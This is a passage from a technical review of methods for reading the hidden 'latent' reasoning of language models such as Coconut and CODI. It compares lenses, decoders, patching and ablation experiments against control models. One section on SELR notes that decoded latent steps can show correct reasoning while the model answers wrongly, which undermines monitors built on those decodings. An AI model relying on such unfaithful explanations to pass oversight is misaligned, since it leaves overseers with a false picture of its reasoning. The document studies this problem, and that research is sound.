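The pause-token control feeds nothing back, yet it has a higher overall hit rate than CODI (62.1% against 41.5%). This is strong evidence against treating a high hit rate as a sign of latent recurrence, but it doesn't mean the control contains more of the solution.

The overall rate is the share of positions that show a correct value, so a repeated value counts each time. A model that showed one correct value at all seven positions would score 100%, while a model that showed different correct values at three positions and punctuation at the other four would score 43%. The pause-token model seems closer to the first case. Only 1.9% of the variation in its vectors is between positions, compared with 72.6% between problems, so it probably gives much the same list at every position. Each of CODI's four readable positions has a higher hit rate than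 any position in the control.

The hits may also rank lower in the lists, since the pause-token model's top token in the study's examples is usually the marker that introduces the answer. Counting how many different intermediate values appear across a problem's lists would be a fairer comparison, but none of the three measures does this.

#### Order and superposition

Step alignment falls sharply along the sequence in every trained model. In CODI it falls from 63.9% at position 0 to 15.3% at position 2 and 3.2% at position 4. In the pause-token model it falls from 48.3% at the first position to 0.2% at the last. The researchers conclude that the latents don't form an ordered scratchpad.

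This measure is too strict to support that conclusion on its own. If CODI puts its results at positions 0, 2 and 4, its second result is at the third position, where the measure requires the third step, so a model could display every result in the right order and still fail. Many problems also have too few steps to fill seven positions. Ouali and colleagues' test requires the right order but allows gaps, and CODI on Llama passed it on more than a third of questions.

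The superposition rate is 23.1% for the pause-token model, 12.6% for CODI and 10.7% for Coconut. The researchers interpret the low rates as a failure to find the multiple candidates that Coconut supposedly holds in arithmetic. However, the measure is based on pairs of values from the same gold trace, which are usually successive steps of one solution. It could miss a latent that held 180 and 9 as the first steps of two alternative solutions, because the trace might contain only one of them.

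### A higher background rate on Llama

The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The base model's hit rate rose to 30.7%, slightly above CODI's 30.2%. Coconut reached 72.5%, the pause-token control 58.2% and the explicit model 27.4%, while perturbed Coconut fell to 9.0%.

An overall hit rate of 30% is therefore no evidence that a Llama model has learned to reason in latents. CODI and the base model can still differ widely at individual positions. CODI's hit rate is 71.8% at position 0, compared with 34.0% for the base model, but only 0.8% at position 2, compared with 35.0% for the base model.

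CODI's regular alternation also disappears. Its rates are highest at positions 0, 3 and 6, whereas the CODI model in the template experiment, also based on Llama, had its results at positions 2 and 4. The readable positions may therefore differ between trained models, even when they share a base model and training method.

A control model also produces search-like readouts on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles. The researchers used Hao and colleagues' method to score the next category after each number of latents. After four latents on GPT-2, a category leading to the correct answer scored highest in 97.3% of puzzles for the pause-token control and 92.9% for Coconut. Both models also concentrated more probability on fewer candidates as the number of latents grew. For perturbed Coconut, which feeds its vectors back, unlike the pause-token control, the share of puzzles where such a category scored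 highest fell from 90.7% after one latent to 70.9% after four. The apparent narrowing of a search thus depends more on the curriculum than on recurrence.

Attention maps should also be compared with those of control models, because the base and explicit GPT-2 models direct considerable attention to the added positions even though neither has learned to use them. Attention to a latent is therefore poor evidence that the model reasons with it.

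### Controls may compute the values too

One objection to these comparisons is that the readout may be correct in the controls too. The pause-token model learned from the same equations as Coconut, and it can attend to the question and pass information through 12 layers at every added position. It also solves 26.4% of the problems, compared with about 17% for GPT-2 models trained to answer directly. If the projection shows 24 because the model has multiplied 4 by 6, the projection has found a real intermediate value.

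The pause-token model tests whether a value depends on feeding vectors back. It can't test whether the readout shows values the model hasn't computed, because the model may compute them without any feedback. That test needs a model that doesn't compute the intermediate results. Base GPT-2 comes closest, since it solves only 1.4% of the problems and has a hit rate of 0.4%.

The hits in base Llama are harder to interpret. The model solves only 7.7% of the problems, but it may compute the first step of many others. Some hits may also be numbers from the question that happen to equal an intermediate result. A comparison with random values, like the one Ouali and colleagues ran, would show how many hits to expect by chance.

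The controls therefore undermine claims about why a value is readable more than the claim that it is present.

### Removing all the thoughts

The simplest way to test whether a model depends on its latents or pause tokens is to remove them at test time. The table compares the overall hit rate with arithmetic accuracy before and after removing them.

| Base model | Model | Hit rate (%) | Accuracy with thoughts (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
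|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Pause-token | 62.1 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| | Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| | Perturbed Coconut | 42.1 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| | CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Pause-token | 58.2 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| | Coconut | 72.5 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| | Perturbed Coconut | 9.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| | CODI | 30.2 | 44.6 | 23.5 |

The hit rate predicts neither accuracy nor dependence on the thoughts. The GPT-2 pause-token model has the highest hit rate in its group and the smallest loss, while CODI has the lowest hit rate and loses 16 points. (An appendix table gives CODI's accuracy after removal as 24.8% instead of 25.6%.)

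The size of each loss overstates what the thoughts contribute, because removing them also creates a condition that may never have occurred in training. Without its latents, Coconut on GPT-2 scores 7.7%, less than half the accuracy of a model trained to answer directly. The latents evidently matter, but some of the loss comes from this mismatch with training.

Perturbed Coconut improves without latents on GPT-2, probably for a related reason. Its training mixes stages, and in the earliest one the model writes out all its equations. Removing the latents may prompt it to do so again. Its score of 39.1% is close to the explicit model's 41.9%, and on Llama its 49.4% is not far below the explicit model's 53.3%. If this explanation is right, the gain comes from switching to written reasoning and doesn't show that latents are harmful.

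On ProsQA, removal makes almost no difference to most models, in line with the early-stopping results. Only perturbed Coconut on GPT-2 drops noticeably, from 96.0% to 91.8%.

### Restoring the thoughts in a corrupted run

A model may solve a problem without its latents and still use them when they are there. To test for this, the researchers ran causal tracing, a form of patching. They ran the model on one question, then on a partner question with a different answer, and copied internal states from the first run into the second. They measured how far this restored the original output distribution:

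recovery = 1 − (divergence after patching / divergence before patching).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restored the original output, and 0 means it did nothing.

On GPT-2 arithmetic, the appendix averages imply these recoveries:

| Model | All thought positions restored | Whole question restored |
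|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 69% | 52% |
| CODI | 48% | 60% |
| Pause-token | 43% | 54% |

Thoughts can therefore shift the output back towards the original answer even when the question supports a different one. The same is true in the pause-token control, which supports the reply that its positions contribute to the computation. According to the study's main text, CODI's thoughts contribute more to recovery than its question does, but on average the question contributes more. On Llama, the corresponding recovery from thoughts is only about 20% for Coconut and 29% for CODI.

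The recovery from restoring a single position does not match how readable that position is. In CODI on GPT-2, restoring any one of the first five thought positions gives a recovery of 21% to 23%, even though half of CODI's positions usually decode to an intermediate value and the others almost never do. This fits the earlier explanation that an unreadable position processes the readable vector from the position before it.

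### Removing only the influential directions

The researchers also looked for the part of each latent that affects the answer most. The gradient of the loss with respect to a latent measures how small changes to that latent would affect the probability of the correct answer. For each position, they collected these gradients across problems and found the directions that accounted for 95% of their total squared size. They then removed those directions from the latents and, as a control, removed the same number of random directions instead.

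On GPT-2 arithmetic, removing the influential directions cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while removing random ones left it at 34.6%. CODI's accuracy fell from 41.8% to 35.7% without its influential directions, compared with 41.6% after removing random ones. Coconut had an average of 127 influential directions out of 768, and CODI had 36.

CODI has 51, 64 and 57 influential directions at positions 0, 2 and 4, but 14, 18 and 13 at positions 1, 3 and 5. The answer is therefore sensitive to more kinds of change at the positions where the numbers are readable. This fits the idea that the readable vectors carry values that vary from problem to problem, but the experiment doesn't identify what any direction represents. A direct test would compare these directions with those that separate number tokens in the unembedding matrix.

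On ProsQA, removing the influential directions left accuracy almost unchanged. Making them 100 times as large changed 34.4% of Coconut's answers, compared with 1.2% for random directions. The researchers conclude that models use latents to varying degrees, so "used" versus "unused" is too crude a distinction. But such extreme amplification creates vectors unlike those the model normally produces. The result shows that a latent can change an answer, but not that it usually contributes to one.

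### Zeroing one latent at a time

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* measures how much individual latents contribute. The researchers replaced one latent with a vector of zeros, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how often the final answer changed. They tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

On grade-school arithmetic, several models changed 10% to 20% or more of their answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the figure was mostly below 10%. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI with the same base model, and stronger base models were less sensitive. The effect varied by position, often peaking in the middle of the sequence. The study doesn't compare the sensitive positions with the readable ones.

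To trace how the effect of a change spreads, the researchers then altered one latent, stopped the model at each later one, and measured how much the probabilities for the correct answer had shifted. They did the same for written reasoning, treating each step as a unit. At least 60% of the total influence in written reasoning passed between neighbouring steps. In latent reasoning, more of it skipped intermediate positions, and Coconut often had a strong link from an early latent directly to the last one.

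This weakens the case for reading decoded values as a chain. If one latent decodes to 24 and a later one to 28, the second value doesn't have to depend on the first through the positions between them. The model can attend directly to any earlier position, or calculate both values from the question.

Replacing a vector with zeros may itself disrupt the model, so the researchers compared zeros with five other replacements in CODI on Llama, including average vectors and added noise. The same positions remained sensitive, but weaker or noisier replacements generally changed fewer answers. The differences between positions are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

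### A chess model that ignores what its latents contain

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) shows that zeros can be misleading. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to explain chess positions in five written sections and then choose a move. A Coconut-style curriculum replaced the first two sections with four latents. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good legal moves then raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%.

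Kshirsagar intervened on the latents before and after this last stage, using the same 100 positions, and repeated the later test on 1,000. The table shows the percentage of legal moves. (Ordinary variation between runs accounts for the 58% here instead of 61%.)

| Change to the four latents | Before reinforcement learning | After | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
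| One average latent in all four places | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Replaced with padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Replaced with zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

The model does as well with an average latent, which contains nothing about the current board, as it does with its own latents. So it doesn't seem to need what its latents contain, only an input that it can process normally. Testing with zeros alone would have suggested that the latents are essential. Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning improved the model's weights and its tolerance of disruption, without making it rely on the content of the latents.

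The latents also barely vary between boards. At a given latent position, vectors from different boards have an average cosine similarity of 0.992, both before and after reinforcement learning. The remaining difference, an angle of about seven degrees, could still hold information, so the replacement test is better evidence that the model doesn't use that information.

This result comes from a single training run, and the task does little to make the model rely on its latents, because the model still writes three sections of explanation after them and can use that text to choose a move. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested four arithmetic models that must answer straight after their latents. When they replaced all six latents with averages, by contrast, three of the four models lost 25 points or more.

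Kshirsagar also discusses Switch, a latent reasoner for mathematics based on Qwen3-8B. On problems that Switch had solved using its latents, replacing them with zeros reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping the latent steps reduced it by 19.0 points, and substituting random vectors of the same length reduced it by 9.5 points. The order of severity is the same as in chess, but the Switch paper concludes that the model's latents are useful. This conclusion and Kshirsagar's conclusion about chess can both be right, since random vectors measurably harmed performance in Switch but did no harm that Kshirsagar could detect in chess.

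### A recurrent model that never replaced written steps

Coconut, CODI and most of the controls learned from written equations. Huginn allows a comparison with a model whose internal loop never replaced written steps. Geiping's *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* describes Huginn as a model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 800 billion tokens by a method that needs no specialised reasoning data. Before producing each token, Huginn repeats a group of four layers many times at the same position, whereas Coconut's loop passes from one position to the next.

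Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, applied vocabulary projection to Huginn on problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, with instructions and examples that made it answer immediately. They ran Huginn's loop 16 times and read the output of every layer both by ordinary projection and with what they call the coda lens, which sends the vector through the two layers Huginn uses after the loop before projecting it.

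The two methods gave different readings of the same vectors. After the fourth layer of the loop, projection produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first layer, projection produced numbers and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". A failed readout at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a number is absent, since another method may recover it from the same vector.

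#### No sign of one step after another

Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results. They kept 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, for example, they tracked the ranks of 6 and 7 across the repetitions, using the layer where each readout worked best. If Huginn calculates in steps, 6 should rise towards the top of the ranking before 7 does.

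On average, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the early repetitions, and the final answer stayed ahead. Most examples had a reversal around the sixth repetition, which might mean the model was revising the answer using the intermediate result. Lu and colleagues found no clear evidence of separate steps, but they don't rule out calculations too subtle or spread out for their methods to detect.

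The baseline was the rank of the word "the". Any digit might outrank "the" on an arithmetic problem, so even the intermediate result's rise in rank is weak evidence that the model computed it. An unrelated digit would have been a better control.

Huginn is also poor at arithmetic without written steps, solving only 19% of the full set of one-digit problems. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four repetitions to 4.9% with 32 and then levelled off. With written reasoning, it reached 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under flexible scoring. The loop may therefore contain few intermediate results to find.

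von Busch (2026), in a five-week course project, found that decoded answers in Huginn changed from wrong to right as the repetitions went on. This suggests that the loop improves the answer, but a model can do that without ever computing a separate intermediate result.

### Does readability come from training on text?

The Huginn results fit the suspicion that latents are readable because the model has learned to write out the same steps. But Huginn differs from Coconut and CODI in its architecture, training and task, and any of these could explain the difference in readability. It was presumably also trained on worked solutions in ordinary text, since it solves many more problems when it writes out its reasoning.

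The GPT-2 controls provide better evidence. The base and explicit models have the same architecture and neither was trained with latents, but learning to write equations raises the overall hit rate from 0.4% to 28.2%. Training on text is therefore enough to make some intermediate values readable at positions the model has never used. Liang and Pan's experiment, which removed the teacher's loss, also supports this conclusion.

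On Llama, the pause-token control trained on written equations has a hit rate of 58.2%. The pause-token model that Ouali and colleagues read had no such training and passed their stricter test on only 3.8% of questions. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests differ, but strictness alone can't explain the low score, since CODI passed the stricter test ten times as often.

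Training on text doesn't guarantee readable latents. Perturbed Coconut on Llama was trained on the same equations and answered 51.7% of the problems correctly, but its hit rate was 9.0%, compared with 30.7% for the base model. Perturbed Coconut may write some equations after its latents, as its mixed curriculum would allow, so it may not need to store as many results in them.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on written steps in a model that feeds its vectors back as input. Isolating it would require comparing two GPT-2 models with six latents each, one trained with written equations and the other on answers alone. Both would have to be accurate enough for researchers to be sure that their latents contained something to read.

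## Fitted lenses, trained decoders and probes compared with the raw projection

Vocabulary projection can miss information that isn't aligned with the unembedding matrix. Researchers can look for this information by training an additional readout. But if that readout produces a value that the raw projection misses, the value may have been in the vector, or the readout may have supplied it.

### The tuned lens

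A tuned lens applies a learned correction for each layer before the usual projection:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, U is the unembedding matrix, and A_ℓ and b_ℓ are the learned matrix and offset. Researchers fit A_ℓ and b_ℓ so that the reading at layer ℓ matches the probabilities the model produces at the same position after its last layer. If the model rotates its vectors between layer 8 and the end, A₈ can learn to apply that rotation early.

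A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output probabilities, so it needs no correction at the last layer. Because the latents are last-layer outputs, the lens gives the same token list for them as vocabulary projection. It can only add readings of the earlier layers at each latent position, and its training doesn't push it to pick up content there that never appears in the final readout.

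In 2026, a forum contributor fitted several tuned lenses to the Llama-based CODI model from the template experiment, one on ordinary text positions in 500 grade-school problems and the others on latents. The numbers the contributor was looking for appeared most often with the lens fitted on text. The lenses fitted on latents mostly mirrored the final layer and failed on activations other than CODI's latents.

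The contributor suggests that the text lens did well because latents stay close to the geometry of ordinary text. A shortage of data could also explain the result. The correction for one layer of this model has about 4.2 million weights, but 500 problems provide only 3,000 latents. A lens fitted on so few latents could easily overfit, which would also explain why it failed elsewhere.

The readings also depended on which latents the contributor used for fitting. A lens fitted only on position 5 often produced the word "Therefore", even at positions 1 and 3. With most other lenses, it appeared only after position 3. A lens fitted on positions 1, 3 and 5 produced only numbers, even at position 0, while one fitted on positions 2, 4 and 6 produced more words and line breaks. One would expect the reverse, since this model's numbers are easiest to read at positions 2 and 4.

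On the team problem, the text lens returned the 10 that the contributor mistook for the answer. That 10 could come from a wrong calculation, such as 5 × 2 or 8 + 2, or it could be a number the lens tends to produce. Editing the question would help distinguish these explanations. If the team recruited 6 new members instead of 5, the two calculations would give 12 and 11, while a lens that favours 10 would still show 10.

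### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens measures what a vector tends to make the model write, instead of learning to predict the final readout. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They calculate how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t would alter the final-layer vector at that position and every later one. They then average the results over positions and 1,000 text prompts:

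J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ ≥ t

The result is one square matrix J_ℓ per layer, 768 by 768 for GPT-2 Small. Reading a vector means multiplying it by J_ℓ and then applying the vocabulary projection. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector tends to make the model write, now or later, on average across many contexts.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens can show concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. For example, "halfway" and "done" ranked highly while the model counted to five. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the predicted next token. A latent comes from the end of the network, so applying the lens to the middle layers at a latent position might show concepts that are hard to find in the latent itself.

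#### At the final layer

At the final layer, the Jacobian of a vector with respect to itself is the identity matrix, so the lens reduces to the logit lens. In an ordinary model, a final-layer vector doesn't affect later positions, because they attend to the vectors that enter each layer and never to the output of the last one. Including their zeros in the average shrinks J but doesn't change the ranking.

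Feeding latents back changes this because each latent becomes the next input and can affect the final vectors at all later positions. A Jacobian lens computed on latent reasoning could therefore show that a latent makes the model more likely to write a token later, even if that token scores poorly in the latent's own readout.

However, averaging may make the lens less useful for arithmetic. In the team problem, changing the first intermediate value from 8 to 9 would change the answer from 24 to 27. In another problem, the same change would affect a different answer. When averaged, these specific effects would partly cancel out, perhaps leaving only a general tendency to write numbers.

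#### Poor results on GPT-2

Another forum contributor tried the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, the base of many latent reasoning models. They tested whether the Jacobian lens and the logit lens could recover the model's top next token from earlier layers on 60 prompts. On GPT-2 Small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. In the early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43. On GPT-2 Medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two were practically tied at the remaining layer.

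The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the next five tokens, a task closer to its intended purpose. The contributor fitted it on 30 text sequences, and using 150 made little difference, though that is far fewer than the original 1,000 prompts. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less room for improvement. These were ordinary GPT-2 models, so the experiment doesn't show how the Jacobian lens would perform on vectors that a model feeds back into itself.

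A ranking test can mislead because a readout can score well by favouring common tokens. When the contributor kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's weights, the Jacobian lens appeared to win at seven of the 11 layers. But it had only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, and these were generic ones such as commas and spaces. Anyone comparing lenses on latents should therefore also look at the top tokens.

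### Feeding back only labelled directions

The Jacobian lens gives each token its own direction at every layer. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, use these directions to build the state that a model carries from one round of reasoning to the next. Their main model is Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They add eight extra positions after the question and repeat three operations for up to eight rounds:

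1. Take the vector h at each extra position after layer 28.
2. Approximate h as a weighted sum of layer 28's token directions.
3. Build a new vector from layer 12's token directions, using the same weights, and add it to the model's state at that layer.

The weights a in the second operation minimise

½‖h − Da‖² + λ₁ Σ aᵥ + ½λ₂ Σ aᵥ², with every aᵥ ≥ 0,

where D contains the token directions. The λ₁ term pushes weights towards zero, so only some tokens remain active. Any part of h that these directions don't capture is lost. Unlike a Coconut latent, the carried state therefore can't contain anything without a token label.

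This restriction doesn't seem to hurt performance. With trained settings for the extra positions, J-CoT averaged 50.2% on eight mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, while Coconut averaged 45.0% on the same base model. On ProsQA, J-CoT scored 88.8%, compared with 84.0% when the model carried its full hidden vector instead.

A few tokens per position may be enough to preserve most of the carried state's benefit. On four benchmarks, limiting each extra position to six weighted tokens, 48 in total, lowered average accuracy only from 53.9% to 53.0%. Preventing the model from reading the carried state lowered it to 49.5%, so the 48 tokens preserved about 80% of the benefit.

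The labels may still not form a readable explanation. Wu and colleagues don't require each label to be a complete concept, and their experiments measure performance, not whether a person can follow the reasoning. The latents in Latent-SFT are also mixtures of labelled tokens, but their highest-weighted tokens are mostly unintelligible.

### Decoders that write whole equations

Even a good list of tokens leaves a reader to work out how the numbers fit together. The decoder in SIM-CoT writes out a whole equation from a single latent. It has the same architecture as the reasoning model but receives only the latent, not the question. Its training loss for step k is

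loss = −Σₜ log p(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,₁, …, yₖ,ₜ₋₁),

where zₖ is the latent and the y's are the tokens of the written step.

In an example from Wei and colleagues, the decoder produces a complete solution to a problem about watermelons:

- 0.3 × 120 = 36
- 120 − 36 = 84
- ¾ × 84 = 63
- 84 − 63 = 21

Because a decoder can write 0.3 as several tokens, it avoids the trouble that Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search had with percentages.

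SIM-CoT trains the latents and the decoder together, which makes the latents easier to decode, so the decoder's success doesn't show that an ordinary Coconut latent contains a whole equation. To test that, researchers could freeze a trained Coconut model and fit a decoder to its latents.

#### What the decoder might add

A decoder is a language model, so it can do some arithmetic itself. If a latent contains only 120 and 36, the decoder may still write 120 − 36 = 84. If it contains all three numbers, the decoder can infer the minus sign. Correct operators in the decoded equations therefore don't prove that the latents encode operators, which rarely appear in the raw projection.

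One way to find the source of the 84 is to give the decoder the start of the equation and vary either the latent or the numbers.

| Latent supplied | Start of the equation | Decoder's next number | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From this problem | 120 − 36 = | 84 | Latent or decoder |
| Average over many problems | 120 − 36 = | 84 | Decoder |
| From this problem | 120 − 30 = | 84 | Latent |
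| From this problem | 120 − 30 = | 90 | Decoder |

These tests wouldn't show whether the reasoning model uses the 84. Researchers could test that by patching in a latent from another problem and checking whether the decoded equation and the model's answer change together.

The decoder's size also affects training. Wei and colleagues added decoders of three sizes to a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B, which solved 52.7% of the arithmetic problems without one. A one-billion-parameter decoder raised this to 56.1%, but decoders with 3 and 8 billion parameters lowered it to 50.4% and 50.0%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger decoders' representations match the small model's less well. Another possibility is that a stronger decoder can fill in more of the missing information itself, so the latents don't have to contain the whole step.

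#### A model that decodes its own latents

In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) train one model both to answer from its latents and to translate them into written steps, so they don't need a separate decoder. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with six latents, their method, SELR, solved 42.5% of GSM8k problems, compared with 30.8% for their Coconut model and 64.1% for written reasoning. In a simpler version, removing the translation task lowered accuracy from 35.0% to 34.0%, so learning to explain the latents didn't make the model worse at arithmetic.

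During translation, the model sees its latents but not the question, so it can't solve the problem again from the original text. It can still calculate from any numbers in the latents. In one example, Tom's ship sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM, then returns at 6 miles per hour. The decoded steps correctly give the length of the return trip as five hours (4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30, 30/6 = 5), but the model answers 2.

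Zhao and colleagues conclude that the decoded steps aren't how the model reached its answer. The latents might contain only the four numbers from the question, with the arithmetic done during the decoding run. Training encourages this, because the target is always the gold trace, even when the model would answer incorrectly. Monitoring based on the decoded steps could therefore show correct reasoning when the model's answer is wrong.

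Zhao and colleagues also trained SELR on a model that handles images, and had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 1 how well the decoded reasoning agreed with the final answer. The average rating was 0.49 to 0.53 for correct answers and 0.24 to 0.27 for incorrect ones, depending on the version. They interpret the gap as evidence that the decoded text reflects the model's reasoning. But a decoder that always wrote the correct solution would produce a similar gap, because its text would agree with the model's answer only when that answer was correct. A better test would be whether the decoded steps lead to the model's wrong answers, and the low scores suggest that they often don't.

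### Comparing latents with written steps

Another approach is to compare latents with the hidden vectors that a model produces when it writes out its reasoning. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, using Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged a few neighbouring latents to represent each reasoning step, then compared the average with the hidden vector at the end of the written step.

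A linear map trained on 1,000 problems to turn one vector into the other raised cosine similarity by 0.61 compared with leaving the averaged latents unchanged. A separate test used vocabulary projection on the averages to look for tokens from the written step. The top token was correct 38% of the time, and the only baseline given is random guessing.

Neither comparison is a very strict test. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a map between two 4,096-number vectors has about 16.8 million weights, while 1,000 problems supply perhaps a few thousand steps. If the vectors for written steps are all fairly similar, a map could also score well by outputting roughly their average. Training the map on latents from the wrong problems would show how much of the gain comes from this averaging. A better baseline for the token test would be always guessing the most common token in the written steps.

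Averaging also changes the readout. Suppose two neighbouring latents, with no further normalisation, give these scores:

| Token | First latent | Second latent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 28 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| `>>` | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Each latent's top token is a number, but the top token of their average is a closing bracket. The 38% figure therefore can't be compared directly with success rates for individual latents, and it could be higher or lower than the rate without averaging.

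Interventions by Chang and colleagues suggest that the models often don't need the latents, even though the paper calls them faithful encodings of the reasoning steps. Removing every latent changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing a problem's latents with those from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95.0%.

Chang and colleagues also used the linear map during reasoning to push latents towards the vectors for written steps. This raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points across their models. The gain suggests that the map captures something useful, but showing that the direction matters would require a comparison with edits of the same size in random directions.

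### Training that changes the raw readout

Training can also change the latents themselves, which may make the raw projection easier or harder to read. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* presents PMPS, which compares latents with written reasoning through learned reference vectors, or prototypes. A small network maps the latents and the hidden vectors from written reasoning into a shared space, where each vector gets a score for every prototype. Training rewards matching score patterns and encourages the model to use all the prototypes about equally.

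The researchers compared the six latents from GPT-2 versions of CODI, SIM-CoT and PMPS on 100 arithmetic problems. In CODI, the average cosine similarity was 0.693 within the odd-numbered latents, 0.800 within the even-numbered ones, and only 0.250 between the two groups. If the numbering starts at 0, the odd-numbered latents, which vary more, are at the positions where CODI's numbers are usually readable. That would make sense, since those latents have to represent different values while the others mostly decode to punctuation.

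In SIM-CoT, the last three latents had an average similarity of 0.805, compared with 0.591 for the first three. PMPS showed neither pattern. It also solved 44.4% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 42.1% for SIM-CoT and 40.9% for CODI.

More varied latents can produce more varied token lists, but those lists won't necessarily be more readable. PMPS aligns latents with written reasoning only after the small network has transformed both, so its training doesn't directly push a latent towards the token for 24 or 28. Searching for intermediate values in the latents of all three models would show whether PMPS improves the raw readout or only makes the latents less alike.
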